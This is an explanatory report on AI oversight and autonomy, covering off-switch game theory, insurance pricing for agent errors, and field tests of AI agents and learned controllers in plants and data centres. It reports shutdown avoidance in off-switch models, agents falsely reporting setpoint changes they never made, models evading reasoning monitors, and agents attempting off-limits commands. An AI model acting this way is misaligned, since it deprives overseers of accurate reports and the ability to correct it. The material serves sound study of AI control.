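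Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's true value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when her decisions follow the true value more closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. A robot that is nearly certain has a σ² close to zero, so it gains little from her judgment but still loses value when she makes mistakes.

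A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. One paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off-switch. The worry is that a robot might wrongly treat competent adults the same way.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the right level of uncertainty as a fine balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) warns that a robot that learns a person's preferences through machine learning risks disabling its off switch if the person is not fully rational and the robot's model leaves out its own uncertainty.

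The game also attaches no penalty to asking, lasts only one round, and gives the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. If there were another way, the robot might disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that both sides see the same facts, and finds that an AI can have reason to avoid shutdown even when the person is rational and shares its goals. For example, an agent may have seen that a backup exists when the technician hasn't. The technician would sensibly refuse a risky command, so if the agent can't pass on what it knows, running the command without asking can be better for both of them. More information does not reliably fix this, since it can make the AI defer to the person more or less.

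The theorem's biggest assumption is that the robot aims to benefit the person. Developers don't build today's language-model agents to maximize an explicit estimate of that benefit, so the theorem is more useful as advice to designers than as a prediction of what existing agents will do.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends this to a task with many steps, where the person can't watch them all. At each step, an existing AI agent proposes an action, and a control layer around the agent chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

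| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

When the AI acts without asking, the person can't stop the action, even while overseeing. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations where forcing an intervention is too expensive or impossible. Safety therefore depends entirely on the AI asking at the right times.

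Their main theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from *ask* to *play* at some step, the person does not lose by it. This needs two assumptions:

1. The game is a "Markov potential game". This means that a single function, shared by both players, tracks their incentives. Whenever either player changes strategy, that player's own expected score changes by exactly as much as the function does.
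2. Being asked is not valuable to the person in itself. More precisely, the part of the person's score outside the shared function must not fall when the AI stops asking. This rules out, for example, a trainee who learns from each question.

If playing raises the AI's score, it raises the shared function by the same amount. The person's score is the shared function plus a remainder. By the second assumption, playing does not lower the remainder, so the person's score also rises.

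The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the person the same score. Overman and Bayati use one that subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing, much like L and c in the basic model. But the theorem is then nearly a tautology, because anything that raises the AI's score raises the person's too. Making the score match what the person cares about is the hard part, and the theorem assumes this has been done.

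The paper also shows that if the match is imperfect, with each player's score including a private part of at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. With γ at 0.99, a private part of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. In the paper's gridworld test, the penalty was 0.1 for asking a question and 50 for stepping into lava, so a private part equal to the question penalty at each step could in principle do almost as much harm as the lava.

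In that test, they trained an agent to cross a grid and then added lava to its usual route. The simulated person could recognize danger but did not know the way, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After about 2,500 rounds of training, the pair had stopped entering the lava and had cut their use of asking and overseeing from about half of the steps to 28%.

A second test used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One copy of a language model played the AI, and another, trained separately, played the person. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. No human took part, and in the simulation asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm, so d in the basic model was 100%. The test shows that the two models can learn when to ask, but it did not cover what happens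 when the reviewer misses a problem.

### Putting a price on an agent's errors

An insurer would need dollar figures for L and p. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating them for each job from the record of the agent's actions, because the same command can be harmless in a test system and very expensive in a bank.

The method scores each action on how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the record shows that the agent caused the harm. It then multiplies the result by a number for irreversibility. Reading a file gets 0, a database entry that someone can roll back gets 0.2, a completed payment gets 0.9 and a permanent deletion gets 1. An action that changes nothing therefore adds no risk, whatever its other scores. The score for the whole job gives extra weight to the riskiest actions, so that a hundred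 harmless reads don't mask one deletion.

From this score and the customer's circumstances they calculate the probability and size of a loss, and then the premium:

P = (1 + θ)E[L] + λCVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the expected loss and θ is a markup on it. CVaR₉₅, the "conditional value at risk", is the average loss among the worst 5% of cases, and λ sets how much this average adds to the price.

In one worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then changes a company's live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything, and most of the risk comes from the database change, which the agent makes without a trial run. Xu and colleagues put the chance of failure at 22% and the expected loss at $6,453. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. The premium adds together the expected loss with a 5% markup, 0.3 times that worst-case average (λ = 0.3) and a $50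 fee. The total is $12,324, almost twice the expected loss.

Insurance moves a loss to someone else without preventing it. To prevent losses, Xu and colleagues add a rule to intervene whenever doing so is expected to save more than it costs, the same comparison as in the basic model. On 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, the rule intervened in 18.8% of jobs and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that intervened on every dangerous type of command did so in 25.7% of jobs and left that average loss at about $5,000.

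This test used real agent actions but synthetic losses. Insurers don't yet have a history of claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues assigned dollar amounts using invented customer profiles and publicly known incidents. They also assumed how much of the loss an intervention would prevent. The 72% therefore shows that the rule picks out the jobs they had scored as expensive. It doesn't measure how much money a real reviewer would save. In an expert check, 295 of 300 labels needed no changes, which supports the categories more than the dollar amounts.

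The risk score may also be unreliable. When one coding job failed and another succeeded, the score was higher for the failed job only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score of zero for every read also seems too low. When Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 public security incidents into their categories, 93% involved exposed private data or secrets. Their rules give a high score to sending an external message, but an agent can also expose data by showing it to the wrong user.

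An insurer may go out of business even with a good estimate for each job. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. Pooling many customers doesn't help much if one bad model update can affect them all, as with the 1,000 buildings that run the same software. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, because a general-purpose agent has no comparable past jobs to learn from.

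### Three rules that can disagree

The λ in the premium formula raises the question of whether a rare disaster should count for more than its contribution to the expected value, which the basic model does not address. Of three common decision rules, one uses expected value alone, another caps the probability of disaster, and the third subtracts a penalty for tail risk.

Suppose an AI controller saves $300 a night at a cooling plant but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each night of causing a $10 million failure. A technician who approves its commands costs $100 a night and would prevent 60% of these failures. The owner can also keep running the old program, which saves nothing and, for simplicity, carries no such risk.

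| Rule | AI acts alone | AI asks first | Old program | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $200 | $160 | $0 | Act |
| Expected value minus 0.1 × CVaR₉₅ | $0 | $80 | $0 | Ask |
| At most 1 failure per million nights | 10 per million | 4 per million | 0 | Refrain |

A $10 million loss once in 100,000 nights has the same expected value as a $100 loss every night. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for a company with hundreds of plants and plenty of cash, but less reasonable for one that a single failure would bankrupt.

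Aviation regulators use a ceiling, expecting any system failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A ceiling like this is easy to state and hard to weaken through negotiation, but it doesn't account for benefits. In the example, the owner would have to refuse the AI even if it saved $30,000 a night.

Britain's standard for safety at work, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires an employer to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. It would apply to the example if the failure could injure people. The technician would cost $100 a night and reduce the expected loss by $60, which fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But $100 is probably not *grossly* more than $60, so the employer would have to pay for the technician.

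The result of a tail penalty depends on its weight. With λ at 0.3, as in the database example, the owner should keep the old program. The 5% cutoff also works poorly for very rare disasters. When a loss happens on fewer than 5% of nights and the other nights cost nothing, CVaR₉₅ is 20 times the expected loss, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million gets the same penalty as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000. To tell these apart, the owner would have to look at something like the worst 0.01% of nights, where there is even less data.

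### Unknown probabilities and other people's losses

All three rules need the probability of failure, and nobody knows it for a new system. In the example, asking has a higher expected value than acting alone once the chance of failure is above 1 in 60,000 per night. Above 1 in 20,000, the old program is best. So the owner only needs to know which of these ranges the probability falls in.

But experience can't supply even that, because after n nights without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A year without a failure rules out only rates above about 1 in 120 per night. Showing that a plant meets the ceiling of one in a million would take about 8,200 years without a failure. Crash rates for driverless cars are similarly hard to establish. Aircraft engineers partly get around this by calculating from the known failure rates of separate parts, but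 that is much harder for a neural network that retrains every day.

The rules also depend on whose losses L includes. Suppose the owner would pay only $2 million of the $10 million, and the rest would fall on tenants who could not recover it. The plant would be just as dangerous, but the owner would now value acting alone at $280 a night and asking at $192. The owner would also prefer acting alone with the tail penalty at 0.1, which favored asking when L included everyone's losses.

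Insurance or legal liability can return those losses to the owner's calculation, but only to the extent that someone has to pay for them. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the insured loss excludes anything below the deductible or above the policy limit, and it is smaller when the cause is hard to prove. Even when everyone's losses are counted, using expected value raises an ethical problem, because the owner gets the savings while the tenants bear much of the risk, perhaps without knowing it.

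A ceiling on the probability of failure protects the tenants better because it doesn't depend on who pays. But a ceiling for each plant does not limit the total risk across all plants. If 1,000 plants each exactly meet the standard of one failure per million nights, a $10 million failure will still happen somewhere about every three years on average.

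## Controlled tests of AI agents given equipment or whole tasks

To decide whether an AI may act alone, an owner needs to know how often it is right and how many of its errors a check would catch. Researchers can estimate both by running an agent many times on the same task. If they change only one thing between runs, such as a permission or a piece of information, they can also measure its effect. But the runs are usually short, and researchers tend to pick equipment that an agent can't damage much, so these tests are better at finding common errors than rare disasters.

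### An agent on a working air-handling plant

Joo and Kim tested their agents on a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber and that several research groups use every day. A rotor containing a water-absorbing material dries the air. A chilled-water coil, electric heaters and a humidifier then adjust the temperature and humidity of most of it before it enters the chamber.

The agents had two tasks. In each run, the safety layer accepted changes to only one setpoint, and the agent did not know in advance which one or what its limits were. Every ten minutes, a program prompted the agent to continue. The run ended when the agent declared the job finished, time ran out, the safety layer blocked five commands in a row, or one of the plant's own safety rules stopped the run.

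| | Humidity task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21°C | Warm the chamber by 0.6°C (anything from 0.3 to 0.9°C counted) |
| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, from 3% to 7% | Supply-air temperature, from 15 to 21°C |
| Runs that reached the target band | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time taken after the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

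In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%. When the dew point neared the top of the band, the agent lowered the setpoint to 5.5% without being told to.

Both failures began on weekdays, when the chamber was still warm from other people's experiments. In one run, the agent sent no command for three hours. The other run ended after 41 minutes. Joo and Kim note that neither run shows whether the target could have been reached.

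Twelve successes in 14 runs is 86%, but with so few runs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%. The test is even weaker evidence about accidents, because if nothing breaks in 14 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one breakage in five runs. The runs also lasted hours at most, and the program restored the original setpoint after each one, so small errors could not build up over months. Evidence about such buildup has to come from plants that have used learned controllers for much longer. Mistakes are also less serious in a test chamber than in, say, a chemical reactor.

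The study gives stronger evidence about what an agent needs to know. Joo and Kim replayed nine tasks from the plant's records to four models, with and without a long description of the plant. In one task, the agent had to explain two unscheduled stops that looked like a fault but came from the machine's automatic control. With the description, the models avoided the main trap in 80% of trials, compared with 60% without it. The smallest model with the description scored higher than the largest model without it.

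Most of this gain came from tasks whose answers were in the description. The models could also search the plant's operating journal for lessons from past incidents, but they used the search tool in only 4 of the 80 trials that involved diagnosing an incident.

### Why the safety layer blocked 25 commands

During the 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which blocked 25 of them. Of the blocked commands, 15 would have changed a setpoint that was off limits in that run, 9 exceeded the limit on total change, and 1 was too big a step.

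Many of the 25 blocked commands, which made up 41% of the total, were reasonable. Eleven were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The agents also had to discover the limits by having commands refused. One agent tried to change the rotor's setpoint, was refused, and ten seconds later changed the humidity setpoint, which was permitted.

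The limit on total change made the temperature task harder. The agent could change the supply air temperature by at most 3°C, and each degree warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2°C. It could therefore warm the chamber by about half a degree, which was enough to enter the band but not quite the 0.6°C in its instructions. One run ended because the agent kept requesting further changes after reaching the limit. An owner can use a log of such refusals to see which limits get in the way of the job.

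The study can't show how much harm the layer prevented. Every run used the same layer, so there is no comparison with agents that had only a written instruction to stay within limits, and some of the blocked commands might only have wasted energy. Still, Joo and Kim conclude that an agent should act on industrial equipment only through a layer that doesn't depend on the agent. This seems right, since the agents tried to change whatever setpoint looked relevant to the goal.

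### Reports of changes that never happened

The agents were better at controlling the plant than at describing what they had done. In at least 4 of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. The worst case was a temperature run in which the agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five changes, and for four of them it gave a value it claimed to have read back from the plant. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant both times.

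Two AI judges compared the factual claims in each message with the evidence the agent had at that point. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of the claims made by GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, had no support. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which took readings from the plant before every message, the range was 4% to 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, but the other judge gave very similar scores.

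Joo and Kim tried putting the current readings into every prompt and asking again whenever GLM-5.2 answered without using a tool. In comparable runs, the share of unsupported claims was 31% to 38% with these changes and 47% to 59% without them. The runs with the changes were also shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

False reports undermine oversight by a human on the loop. A technician who followed the three-hour run by reading the agent's messages would have thought the agent was adjusting the plant normally and had no reason to step in. The safety layer's log was correct throughout because it recorded the agent's commands, not its descriptions of them.

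Monitoring a model's written reasoning instead of its messages may not solve the problem. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although most of the evidence came from tests in which the model was told to do so.

### A language model in a greenhouse

Joo and Kim did not compare their agents with an ordinary controller, so their live runs don't show whether an agent does the job any better. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) made this comparison in a smaller experiment, reported in *Large Language Models for Control*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, direct control of the heater and fan in a greenhouse measuring 50 by 50 by 60 cm, with a live plant inside. In some versions, the model received only the target temperature and the current temperatures inside and outside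 the greenhouse. In others, it could also look up past experiments or use a prediction model to estimate the effect of a given setting.

Every version followed the target temperature. The extra tools changed how the controller behaved more than they reduced the error. The researchers also changed the controller's priorities by asking it in plain English to use the fan less, but the versions with prediction models then did worse when the target temperature fell, because the fan was the main way to cool the greenhouse.

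In a companion paper, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), the same researchers compared GPT-4o with two other controllers. The one with the lowest average error used model predictive control, a standard method that calculates the best commands from a mathematical model of the process. The other used reinforcement learning. When nothing discouraged fan use, it left the fan on for the whole experiment and had to run the heater continuously to compensate.

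The best language-model version behaved much like model predictive control, though it used the heater and fan more. But the temperature sensor could be off by half a degree, so the researchers say it is hard to call any controller superior. The language model had a clearer advantage in setup, because it needed no training and little engineering knowledge.

The logs contain a failure similar to the false reports in Joo and Kim's plant. The greenhouse was at 28.4°C, the target was 31°C, and the model had been told to consult an earlier experiment. It looked up when that experiment took place but never retrieved the readings. It then set the heater to 75%, turned the fan on, and cited "historical data" as its reason. The air outside was 22.6°C, so the fan was working against the heater.

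Rasheed and colleagues also describe a decision that they present as good but that looks like an error. The target was 30°C, and a prediction model estimated that full heat would bring the greenhouse to 30.08°C and 80% heat to 28.93°C. The language model chose 80%, which came closest to 30°C according to the published summary of its evidence. The language model also cited a risk of overshooting, which the prediction hardly supports. Written reasons make such errors easier to find, but they can prevent an error only if something checks them before the heater setting changes.

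In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of this kind of control, Du and Chan (2026) cite the greenhouse as their example of a language model controlling equipment directly. They think direct control is rarely the best approach, because it comes with no guarantees and suits only slow processes that can tolerate delays. They prefer to have the model adjust targets every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller does the fast work, which is roughly how Joo and Kim's agents worked.

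### Testing a recovery plan before anything moves

A simulator can test a command before it reaches the equipment. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this when something goes wrong in a process plant. They ran all their tests on simulated plants, with two small OpenAI models.

One of the plants is a tank in which chemicals react and give off heat, with a jacket of coolant around it to carry the heat away. Fouling, a build-up of deposits, gradually makes the jacket less effective. The system handles this fault as follows:

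1. The cooling valve opens further and further until it reaches its limit, and the reactor keeps getting hotter. Conventional software detects the abnormal readings and identifies the fault.
2. A language model looks up the relevant equipment, connections and limits in a database about the plant. It then picks an operating state to aim for.
3. Another language-model agent proposes new setpoints for the temperature, the liquid level and the inlet flow. More cooling is no longer possible, so the solution is to let in less of the chemicals, which reduces the heat.
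4. A simulator tries out these setpoints on a copy of the reactor with the same fault.
5. Ordinary software checks whether the simulated reactor recovers in time and stays within its limits. If it does, the setpoints go to the reactor. If it doesn't, the model gets a description of what went wrong and tries again.
6. If the model uses up its five retries, a preset safety routine takes over.

In the example that Vyas and colleagues plot, the reactor's temperature rose above its normal safety threshold before the new setpoints brought it down. The reactor then ran stably but produced less.

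They ran each of three faults ten times per model:

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling | 8 of 10, 51 seconds | 9 of 10, 43 seconds |
| Weak outlet pump | 10 of 10, 51 seconds | 10 of 10, 37 seconds |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10, 54 seconds | 4 of 10, 51 seconds |

The times are averages for a whole run. The language model took only two or three seconds to make a single proposal, and looking up data, simulating and checking took most of the remaining time. This is fast enough for a process that changes over minutes, but not for equipment that has to respond within milliseconds. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as failed whenever the safety routine had to take over, so the failures in the table are not accidents.

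GPT-4.1-mini always found a safe plan for the stuck valve, after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded once its first attempt was rejected. Feedback from a checker seems to help a model fix a small mistake, but not a basic misunderstanding of the fault.

The other simulated plant pumps liquid between tanks. GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. Neither model left out a pump or valve that its plan needed. GPT-4o-mini's errors came from unnecessary actions. When the main pump was failing, it often turned that pump on along with the others, and when only a sensor was faulty, it sometimes switched to the bypass route. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to the pumps and valves on the chosen route, which would not interfere with the task.

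*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), by the same team, compares ways of checking a language model's commands. A check against written rules takes almost no time and catches a command to a valve that doesn't exist, but it would pass a temperature that the cooling system can't reach. A simulation catches that error but takes longer, so the model gets fewer attempts. The tutorial also advises against using language models at all if a table of rules already covers the possible faults.

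The checker would probably perform worse in a real plant than it did in these tests. In the software that the team released with the tutorial, the checker tests plans on the same simulator that stands in for the reactor, so it has a perfect model of the plant. A real plant has worn valves and drifting sensors that its simulator may not include. Other software also gave the language models the name of the fault. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can test plans only against faults that somebody has already modeled. The checker could therefore catch close to 100% of errors for familiar faults but far fewer for an unforeseen combination of failures, which Perrow expected to cause the worst accidents.

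### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

Some errors in the pumping plant came from an agent that went beyond its part of the job, but agents can also cause harm by sticking to their part too strictly. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) found in tests on 12 tasks that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent using the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why.

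In the main experiment, either one agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager, who split up the work, and eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while costing no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so a program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. The agents therefore had to either exceed the budget or miss many cases, and their instructions said that a missed case is fatal.

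With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. But better models didn't make worse teams on every task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

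The records of the sepsis runs suggest that no agent took charge of the whole program. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in human bystanders. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs in which the agents had tested, noticed and fixed problems to the same extent. On the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

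Among the remedies tested, group chats helped some models but not others, and having agents review each other's work made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and also made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to edit anyone's files. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the news task, it closed most of the gap, though one model remained 8 points behind.

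The researchers decided which teams had a safety lead and a safety document, so they can be fairly confident that these changes caused the improvement. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker because they did not control whether agents tested the program, and they relied on another AI model to judge this from the records. They also tested only Anthropic's models, and no real patients depended on the programs.

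The remedy is in tension with the usual advice to give each agent as little access as possible. The programmers already shared a workspace, but most of them treated problems outside their own module as somebody else's job. The safety lead had explicit authority over the whole program and could fix a fault wherever it started. Strictly limiting every agent to its own files might prevent some accidents, but it would also stop any agent from fixing a fault that started in another agent's files.

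## Industrial plants run by learned controllers

Joo and Kim's agents ran a plant for a few hours at a time, but some companies have let AI run working equipment for months or years. Each of these controllers is a learned program with one job, such as cooling a data center, rather than a language model. Most of the published evidence about them comes from the companies that built or bought them.

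### Google's data centers

Google's first system for data center cooling only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending changes that would push the building past its limits.

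The 40% in the title is the cut in cooling energy. Evans and Gao describe the cut as "up to" 40% in one place and as consistent in another. Their published evidence is a graph of one "typical day", on which PUE drops when engineers turn the recommendations on and jumps back when they turn them off. Comparing the same building with itself a few hours apart is a good method, but a single day picked by the developers can't show how much the system saves over a year.

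The data center's operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Google then gave the AI direct control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

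1. The AI, which runs on remote servers, receives a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI picks the actions that should use the least energy while staying within the safety limits.
4. The data center's own control system checks these actions against a separate set of limits and then carries them out.

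Google built eight safeguards around this cycle:

- The AI discards any action it has low confidence in.
- Both the AI and the local control system check each command against limits.
- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is breaking a limit.
- If the AI breaks one, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- The switch is smooth, so the equipment doesn't go through a sudden change.
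- The remote AI and the building stay in constant communication.
- The old rule-based program is ready to take over.
- An operator can override the AI at any time.

Most of these would still work if the AI's predictions were badly wrong, and only the last one needs a person to notice a problem.

Google's engineers also narrowed the range of conditions in which the AI could look for energy savings. Gamble and Gao describe this as a trade-off between risk and reward, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The narrow range seems sensible for a data center, where an hour of overheated servers could cost far more than some extra electricity.

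Compared with historical data from before AI control, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch and about 30% less nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger savings to the growing amount of data. However, the seasons also change over nine months, and cooling is easier in cold weather. One operator praised the AI for learning to take advantage of winter conditions. Gamble and Gao don't say whether they adjusted for the weather, so it may explain part of the increase in savings.

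The figures of 40% under advice and 30% under direct control come from different comparisons, so the difference between them can't be used to measure how much was lost to the narrower limits.

Both figures also cover cooling alone. Google gives its average PUE for 2025 as 1.09, so for every 100 units of energy its computers use, the rest of the site uses 9. Even if all 9 went to cooling, a 30% cut in cooling energy would save about 2.5% of the site's electricity. At a PUE of 1.54, the average in an industry survey that Google cites, the same cut could save up to 10.5%.

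Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what operators could achieve at their own sites. Operators seem wary of giving up control. In the institute's 2025 survey, they were more likely to trust AI to make predictions than to control equipment, according to Digitalisation World's *Uptime Institute's 15th Annual Global Data Center Survey 2025*.

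### A fairer comparison in two buildings

Luo and colleagues adapted Google's algorithm to a university campus and a mixed-use building, and cut the cooling plants' energy use by 9% and 13%. These savings are smaller than Google's but more believable. The AI and the ordinary program ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch, so that neither controller got credit for water the other had cooled. They compared only hours with similar weather and a similar cooling load. They had also tuned the ordinary program beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

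The AI saved less energy in hot weather and when the building needed a lot of cooling, because the machines were running close to full capacity, which left it fewer options. A trial during the hottest months might therefore have found smaller savings. The trials also counted only the energy used by the cooling plant. If the AI saved energy by sending out warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building may have used more energy to compensate.

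Some of the limits were too tight. In some cycles the AI had no permitted action, and the researchers found that the ordinary program was doing things the AI was not allowed to do. They worked with Trane, the company that managed the buildings' control systems, to relax these limits. The plant automatically returned to its ordinary program if the AI found no permitted action or broke a limit by too much. Staff could also end the AI's control manually, and Trane then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume.

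The AI also learned to work around a faulty sensor. A thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than one in the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI therefore set the chiller to 47°F so that the main pipe would read 45°F. This saves energy if the main pipe's thermometer is right, but if the chiller's is right, the water is 2°F too warm and every check still passes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data center system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system might be a form of predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, whose team included DeepMind and Google staff, call the Google system's core algorithm reinforcement learning and say that their own is similar.

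### A distillation column that people ran by hand

The longest-running case is at a Japanese chemical plant in Yokkaichi that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column there separates two substances with similar boiling points. Running it means keeping the liquid at the right level and the product pure, while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the need for fresh steam. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Standard automatic controls couldn't maintain it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

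The plant's owner, JSR, worked with Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, to replace these manual adjustments with reinforcement learning. The companies trained the AI on a simulator based on the plant's design, then checked its choices against live readings and past operating data, including from times when something had gone wrong. They also asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022).

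For the next six months, the AI made recommendations and operators typed in the ones they accepted, according to a talk by Yoshiro Sakura reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Sakura is a manager at ENEOS Materials, which took over JSR's synthetic rubber business in April 2022. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the AI.

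From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the AI ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. The trial resumed after a scheduled shutdown and lasted almost a year in total. During that time, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the same AI model kept working after engineers modified the plant. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By Sakura's 2026 talk, the model had been running for more than four years without causing problems.

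This is a much longer record than a typical experiment provides, but it still doesn't rule out rare failures. By the 3/n rule, 35 days without a failure are consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 12 per day. Four years without one lower that limit to about 1 in 500 per day, if conditions stay the same.

The plant doesn't rely on the AI for safety. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit the AI's commands, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold). Operators can also switch the AI off.

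Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% cut doesn't apply to the whole plant. Yokogawa doesn't describe a test that alternated between the AI and the operators. The column's operators may have used extra steam to be safe, in which case better instructions or a simpler program might have achieved some of the savings. Still, the two companies picked this column because standard methods had failed on it.

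### What an "autonomous control room" does

Yokogawa divides AI for plants into three types. One suggests target values to operators, another enters target values into the existing automatic controls, and the third sets the valves or other equipment directly. The ENEOS column uses the third type. Companies sell all three as AI for running plants, so a buyer has to find out which type a product is.

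Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS system is of the first type. Plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, were using it when Evonik described it in November 2026. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. A dashboard shows operators an efficient way to run the plant under current conditions, and they decide whether to follow it. In its first applications, COMPAS cut steam use per unit of product by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%.

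Evonik measured steam per unit of product, while Yokogawa measured only the steam for one task that operators had been doing by hand. The difference between Evonik's 6% and ENEOS's 40% therefore doesn't show that direct control is better than advice. To find out how much direct control adds, a company would have to run the same AI on the same plant, both controlling it directly and only advising operators.

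In June 2026, Honeywell announced Experion Cognition, a platform that it says makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to deal with abnormal conditions (Honeywell, 2026). Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter of that year. The announcement doesn't specify which decisions take effect without approval, what limits apply to them or what happens when the AI fails.

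The only measured result in the announcement is that, in several pilots, the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. This could be very useful, since operators can fix problems in ten minutes that they couldn't fix in one. But Honeywell doesn't say how often the platform predicted an alarm that never came, which matters most in a plant where real problems are rare.

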